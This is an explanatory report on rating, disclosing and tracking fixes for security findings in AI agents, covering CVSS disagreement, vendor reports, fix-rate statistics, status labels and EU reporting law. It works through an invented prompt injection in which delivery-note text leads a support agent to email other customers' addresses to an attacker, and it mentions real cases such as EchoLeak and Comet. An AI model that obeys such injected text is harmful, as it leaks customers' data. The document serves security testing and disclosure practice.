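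CVSS is the only severity rating system with much public evidence on whether scorers agree, and that evidence comes from ordinary software. NIST compares its analysts' choices with those of organisations that submit their own scores. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 05/13/2025* (2025), the two sides matched on 216 of 320 choices (67.5%) across 40 vulnerabilities. They matched on 53.0% of choices for a software maker in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025), and on 83.8% for a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023), both also from NIST.

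Scope and user interaction cause disagreement there too. For one of the VulDB flaws, NIST's analysts changed the scope from unchanged to changed because they saw data cross a security boundary, the opposite of their choice for EchoLeak. Raters can also agree on most choices and still produce very different scores. Microsoft and the NVD matched on 75% of the choices for EchoLeak, but their scores differed by 1.8 points.

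No comparable test of AIVSS or Microsoft's classification is known. OWASP could easily run one by giving thirty testers the same twenty written findings and measuring how much their scores differ.

### One number or several facts

A large company may have thousands of open vulnerabilities, most of them in ordinary software, and only a handful of people to deal with them. Because CVSS gives each vulnerability a single, familiar number, they can sort the list, set rules such as a deadline of a few days for anything above 9, and compare vendors that describe their flaws in very different language. CVSS is also open, so anyone can recalculate a score from its vector and see which choice produced it, as with EchoLeak's scope. If every agent vendor reported severity in its own way, customers would probably read none of the reports carefully.

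People tend to use the severity rating for decisions it can't support. EchoLeak also has an automated estimate of the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days. In November 2026 that estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of other vulnerabilities, according to GCVE. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier, so a customer who sorted vulnerabilities by this estimate would put one that needs no action near the top.

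The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records separate answers to a few questions instead of adding them up. For EchoLeak, it found no exploitation, judged that an attacker could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total. CISA had first rated the impact as partial, as Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows, but changed this within three days. Because the answers are separate, a reader can see which one changed.

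For an agent, a tester should report at least the impact, the preconditions and the measured success rate separately. In the invented supplier attack, the impact is the loss of the whole customer list. The preconditions are that the attacker can email the agent, that the agent can read the list and send mail outside the company, and that nobody approves the message. The measured rate might be 4 successes in 200 attempts against a named model version and configuration, so the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 5%.

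This takes longer to read than "7.5", and readers may take a rate of 2% to mean the problem is small. Alongside the rate, the tester should therefore state whether the attacks were adaptive and how many attempts a real attacker could make.

The shop can still use a CVSS score, listed with its vector, to place the finding in its queue. The tester should score the complexity as low and explain why in the report: the attacker can resend the email for free and expect it to succeed within days. The separate facts then help the shop choose a repair. For example, its programmers could remove the agent's access to the full customer list, which the agent doesn't need for a question about a supplier's delivery date. The email's success rate would then no longer matter for that list.

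## What customers are told about findings and fixes

When a company rents an agent from a vendor, the vendor decides how much to tell it about the penetration tests, and many customers are told nothing. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes research in which 86% of organisations used vendors' tools without proof that anyone had tested their security.

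### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | Usual readers | What it contains | What the reader can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Customers | The kind of test, its date and its scope | What the testers found and whether the vendor fixed it |
| Summary | Customers and likely buyers | A few lines on each finding, with severity and status | Whether the evidence supports the ratings |
| Full report under a confidentiality agreement | A few named people at one customer | Every finding with its evidence | How rival products did in similar tests |
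| Public report | Anyone | Whatever the vendor and testers agree to publish | Anything they left out |

Salesforce provides an attestation for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026), last updated on 3 November, covers only the tests performed and their scope. Salesforce states that it "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings". Customers can learn from it that a recent test took place, but not whether the test found any flaws or how serious they were.

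Salesforce writes that it fixes vulnerabilities according to company policy and industry practice. For an outside assessment of that process, it refers customers to its SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's account of how a service company runs its security controls. The auditor might confirm that staff log every finding and meet their deadlines, but not check whether a reworded prompt injection still works after a fix.

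*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents using public documents. It found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's defences, except in monitoring. A buyer should therefore treat a certificate as evidence about the company and ask separately about the agent.

Trail of Bits' public account of its Comet audit names the product, the client and the testers, and explains the exploits. But it appeared seven months after the launch, too late for anyone choosing a browser in July 2025, and it doesn't describe the fixes or any retest. A two-page summary with the status of each finding would have described the attacks in less detail, but it would have given Comet users a better idea of whether they still worked.

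Other public accounts, such as those from NVIDIA and IBM, don't name the agents, so buyers can't use these accounts to choose between products. Developers can still learn a lot from them.

### Reasons to withhold detail

If a vendor publishes the wording of an injection that still works, attackers can copy it. Sending the wording to customers in confidence is also risky when thousands of companies use the same hosted agent, because a leak at one would endanger the rest. The testers' evidence may also contain credentials or other customers' data.

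In ordinary software, publishing details of a flaw becomes less dangerous once customers have installed the fix, which can take months. The vendor of a hosted agent can update every customer's copy at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, so it has less reason to stay silent after the fix. But if the fix depends on a model, the old attack text is still a good starting point for new variants, as the VeriGrey searches showed. A vendor could therefore reasonably keep the exact wording of the attack secret even after a successful retest.

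Attackers gain little from learning how often an attack worked or whether the vendor has retested it. Disclosing the entry point is riskier. If attackers learn that the weakness involves delivery notes, they know where to start, but customers need the same fact to watch those notes or keep the agent away from them. A sensible rule would be for vendors to name the entry point immediately if customers can use it to protect themselves, and otherwise to wait for the fix.

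Vendors also have a commercial reason to stay silent, because a company that publishes its flaws may look worse than a rival that has published nothing. The scoring rules that Neelou and colleagues used, from Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, can have this effect. An agent's exposure is rated from 0 to 4 on each of ten factors, and a serious published vulnerability adds up to two points to the relevant factor. An agent that nobody has studied gets no added points. Neelou and colleagues warn readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked, but a buyer who compares only the scores will miss this warning.

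If a vendor won't release the full report, the buyer can ask for an outside expert to read it in confidence. The expert can then say whether the evidence supports the summary, without revealing details of the attacks.

### How many serious findings companies fix

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, publishes yearly figures on how its customers deal with the results. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), written with Cobalt, analyses more than 16,500 tests over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test.

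The report also contains two higher figures that are easy to confuse with the 38%. A typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings of all kinds, and the resolution rate for findings of every severity is 52%. Subtracting the 38% from the 86% would exaggerate the gap, because the 38% appears to be a share of all high-risk AI findings, not a typical organisation's rate. The previous year's figures allow a fairer comparison. In its 2025 announcement, Cobalt reported that customers had resolved 69% of serious findings across all tests and 21% of those in language-model tests.

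A short average fix time can hide a low fix rate. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of 19 days to resolve a serious language-model finding, the shortest for any type of test. But this average covers only the 21% of serious findings that customers had resolved. A vendor with that record could truthfully advertise a 19-day average. Cobalt itself calls the speed "perhaps misleading", because customers probably fixed the easiest problems first.

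The half-life is the time a company takes to resolve half its findings. It is harder to misuse because it also counts unresolved findings. Across all tests, Cyentia found a half-life for high-risk findings of 10 days at the fastest companies and 249 days among the slowest tenth. A vendor that had resolved only 38% of its AI findings would not yet have a half-life to quote for them.

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the low rate largely on flaws in the models, which companies often can't fix themselves. That may be true of many prompt injections, but in Cobalt's 2024 count, SQL injection was the most common finding in AI tests, at 19.4%. Stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a page and other visitors' browsers run it, made up another 9.7%. Companies can usually fix both in their own code. Because the count includes minor findings, it doesn't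 show how many of the unresolved serious ones are flaws like these.

A company can reduce the damage from a flaw in somebody else's model. In one of Cobalt's examples, testers used prompt injection to extract personal data and database table names from a financial company's fraud detection system. The recommended fix was to let the model read only the data fields it needed and to restrict what it could output. The company could do both without waiting for the model's provider.

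Cobalt has a commercial interest in these results, and its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* presents the low resolution rate as a reason to buy continuous testing. The data come from Cobalt's customers, who may take more care than companies that never pay for a test. Cyentia did the analysis independently, but used data that Cobalt exported from its own platform. If a customer fixed a flaw without updating the record, the flaw might appear unfixed.

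Managers' assurances are a poor substitute for such records. In the survey that accompanied the data, 57% of senior executives believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. A customer should ask who confirmed a fix and how. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem. It also warns that testing without these steps ends up being done for show.

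### The claim that 83% of defences lack verification

Neelou and colleagues also report that 83% of the defences claimed for the 100 agents "rest on no public evidence". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* strengthens the claim to "lack independent verification", which sounds as if nobody outside the vendors had tested these defences. Neelou told the outlet that independent verification means evidence from public sources rather than confidential documents. If a vendor hired three outside firms to test its defences and showed their reports only to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, those defences would still count as unverified.

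For this study, a series of AI programs collected vendors' documents, vulnerability records and published research, then used them to score each agent. Nobody attacked the agents. People reviewed the results the programs flagged and approved the final list. Each agent could earn from 0 to 3 points for each of five defences (input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring), with the maximum depending on the evidence.

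| Best evidence for a defence | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Published tests, code that anyone can inspect, or similar public proof | 3 |
| The vendor's technical documentation | 2 |
| An inference from how the agent works | 1 |
| None | 0 |

The 83% is the share of awarded points that had no public evidence behind them, not the share of the 100 agents with unproven defences. It also doesn't measure how often the defences fail.

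The method deliberately favours open products. Adversa AI acknowledges that this penalises strong defences in closed ones, and wants vendors to bear the burden of proof. The scores describe each agent's default settings, so a customer who turned on an optional sandbox may be better protected than the score indicates. The method is lenient towards vendors in letting compliance documents count as public evidence, even though the same study found that certificates reveal little about an agent's defences.

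Adversa AI, the security company that developed the scoring with outside contributors, sells a platform for testing agents, and its *Authors & Contributors* lists all three authors as affiliated with the company. Their advice that buyers should demand test results showing that a defence blocks attacks therefore benefits its business. The advice is still good, because a filter can detect an attack without stopping it. The 83% is best read as a measure of how little a buyer can check from public sources.

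### What a customer report should contain

ZwillGen, the law firm that tested the unnamed consumer assistant, describes its reports in more detail than most testers do. It says its reports cover what a realistic attacker could achieve, how the agent helped, which users or systems the attack could affect, and which controls failed to prevent or detect it. The testers keep the prompts, the agent's plans and tool calls, logs, screenshots and a record of configuration changes.

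ZwillGen also sorts findings into conventional security flaws, unsafe model behaviour, faults in how the agent's parts work together, and design choices with security consequences. This helps the client assign each repair to the right people. A programmer can fix a faulty login check, but a model that keeps trying a blocked task for too long may need further training. The firm also compares the findings with what the client has promised its own customers about security.

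ZwillGen's description doesn't mention the model version, the number of attempts or a retest, and a customer needs to know about all three. In the next table, the furniture shop rents its support agent from a vendor instead of building its own, and the vendor has sent it a report on one finding. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry in the vendor's report | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
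| Tester and payer | An outside firm, paid by the vendor | The payer may influence the scope or the wording |
| Dates | Test 3–14 August 2026, retest 9 September | Later changes may have made the results out of date |
| Access | Customer and employee accounts, plus the code for the search and mail tools | Failed attacks mean less if the testers could see little |
| Environment | A staging copy with invented customers | Staging may differ from the live service |
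| Model and safeguards | The exact model version, system prompt version 14, the injection filter at its normal setting, email approval off | Another model or setting may give another result |
| Attempts and successes | Before the fix, 12 of 40. After it, 0 of 40 with the original text and 3 of 40 with new variants | One success and dozens of successes call for different responses |
| Exclusions | Attachments, and attacks that take more than one message | Nobody has tested these routes |
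| Severity method | CVSS score with its vector, and a separate statement of impact and preconditions | The shop can check the rating and adjust it |
| Status | Mitigated on 9 September, with the retest log as evidence | The shop can decide what to switch off for now |

The shop also has to compare the tested settings with its own. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring each product both as the vendor supplies it and as the customer has set it up, because the two scores often differ considerably. If the shop has connected the agent to its accounting system but the testers did not, the report doesn't cover that connection.

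### Status labels

Vendors often write "resolved" without saying what it means. The word could describe a deleted tool, a new line in the system prompt or a manager's decision to do nothing. Five labels with narrower meanings would cover most cases.

| Label | Meaning | Evidence the vendor should give |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The weakness exists, and no retested change reduces the risk | The date the vendor confirmed it and the planned date of a fix |
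| Mitigated | A change makes the attack less likely or less harmful, but the attack can still succeed or nobody can rule that out | Retest results, the remaining risk and what customers can do |
| Fixed and retested | The vendor has closed the route, and the original attack, its variants and direct tests of the new control all failed | The date, the tester, the configuration and the tests |
| Risk accepted | The vendor has decided to leave the weakness as it is | The reason, the name of the person who decided and a date for review |
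| Waiting on the model provider | A full repair needs a change that only the provider can make | The date of the report to the provider, its reply and the restrictions in place meanwhile |

A finding stays open if nobody has retested the fix, because the fix may be incomplete. For example, Perplexity made a first fix to Comet, and Brave found it incomplete the next day.

A defence that depends on a model will usually stay at "mitigated", however well it does in a retest, because a different text may still get past it. Some vendors will object that this label makes their product look permanently unfinished. They can publish the retest results so that customers can tell a defence that stopped a thousand adaptive attacks from one that stopped ten copies of the same sentence.

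Vendors of hosted products should be especially careful about marking a finding "risk accepted", because the vendor makes the decision and its customers bear much of the risk. Cobalt found that companies often accept such risks to release a product sooner, sometimes without consciously deciding to. A vendor that uses the label should tell customers which risks it has accepted on their behalf, so that they can restrict the agent or stop using it.

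"Waiting on the model provider" can easily become an excuse for a vendor that has restricted neither the agent's tools nor its data. The vendor may depend on the provider to make the model more resistant to attack, but it controls which tools and data the agent can use and can restrict them without waiting.

### From the test to the customer's summary

In the invented finding, an attacker orders a cheap lamp from the furniture shop and writes instructions in the delivery note. An employee later asks the agent to email every customer whose order is late. In 12 of 40 attempts, the agent includes other customers' names and addresses in its email to the attacker.

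The vendor extends its injection filter to check delivery notes and tells the agent in the system prompt to ignore instructions in them. The testers then run the original note another 40 times, and it fails every time. If it still worked 30% of the time, the chance of 40 failures would be less than one in a million, so the changes almost certainly made this note less effective. Its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, by the calculation used for attacks that have never worked.

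The testers also write eight new variants and try each one five times. Three of these 40 attempts succeed, so the attacker can still get customers' addresses, and the finding's status has to be "mitigated". A vendor that didn't test new variants might report it as fixed.

The 30% success rate before the fix and the 7.5% rate after it were measured with different texts, so the vendor would be wrong to say that it has cut the rate from one to the other. The testers didn't try the new variants before the fix, so nobody knows how well they would have worked then. If the vendor has kept a copy of the old version, the testers could run the variants on it to find out.

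All three successes behind the 7.5% figure came from the same variant, which worked in three of its five attempts. An attacker who found that wording might succeed more than half the time, although five attempts are too few for a good estimate. The testers should run this variant another 40 times and tell the vendor about it immediately.

The vendor could then send its customers this summary:

> A shopper can write instructions in a delivery note that make the support agent reveal other shoppers' names and addresses when your staff ask it to email several customers at once. An outside firm that we paid found the problem in August 2026 on a test copy with the same model and safeguards as the live service. The original attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts. We changed our filter and the agent's instructions on 2 September. When the testers tried again on 9 September, the original attack failed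 in all 40 attempts, but new versions worked in 3 of 40, with all three successes coming from the same version. We therefore consider the problem mitigated but not fixed. Until we have fixed it, we ask you to turn on email approval and check each message for other shoppers' details. By 30 September we plan to add a block in the mail tool so that an email can contain only the recipient's own records. The testers will then repeat their attacks, and we will send you the results. We found no sign that anyone has used this attack against a customer, but our logs from before 1 July do not include delivery notes, so we cannot rule it out for that period.

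The summary names the entry point because the shop can act on it, but leaves out the text of the attack. Approval helps here because the employee can see the stray addresses in the draft, whereas the instructions in IBM's GitHub test were hidden.

After the vendor adds the block, the testers would call the mail tool directly to try to send one customer's records to another, and check that the agent has no other way to send email. They would then repeat the tests with the original note and all the variants. If the block stops every message that contains the wrong customer's records, the vendor can change the status to "fixed and retested", even if the agent still tries to follow the notes. Any other harm a note could cause, such as a false delivery date, would need its own finding.

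### What EU law requires since September 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of them apply from December 2027. But manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues point out in *Get Ready* (2026) that companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily before then.

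The manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to Freshfields, a final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

The manufacturer must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and how to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national incident response team may do so instead, as Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers* explains. These duties also cover products already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

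Most findings from a penetration test won't trigger these duties, because only the testers have exploited the weakness. In the invented case, the vendor found no sign of a real attack, so the CRA would not have required it to send the summary. If the vendor had found evidence in its logs that somebody was using the delivery-note attack to steal addresses, the 24-hour deadline could have applied, provided the CRA covers the product.

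Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers a hosted agent depends on how the vendor supplies the agent. The CRA applies to a hardware or software product and its "remote data processing solutions", meaning processing that is part of the product but runs on remote servers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) contrasts this with a service that is merely provided remotely, which does not count as a product. Comet is a browser that people install, and its agent relies on Perplexity's servers, so the CRA probably covers both. A support agent that customers reach only through a website looks more like a service and may fall outside the law. An agent with both a website and an installed app is harder to classify.

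The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Noerr's *EU-Kommission konkretisiert den Cyber Resilience Act* notes that it covers, among other things, which software sold as a service falls within the law. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

The furniture shop therefore shouldn't rely on the CRA to learn about weaknesses in an agent it rents. Its contract could, for example, require the vendor to report serious findings within a week of confirming them, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and to send an update whenever a finding's status changes.
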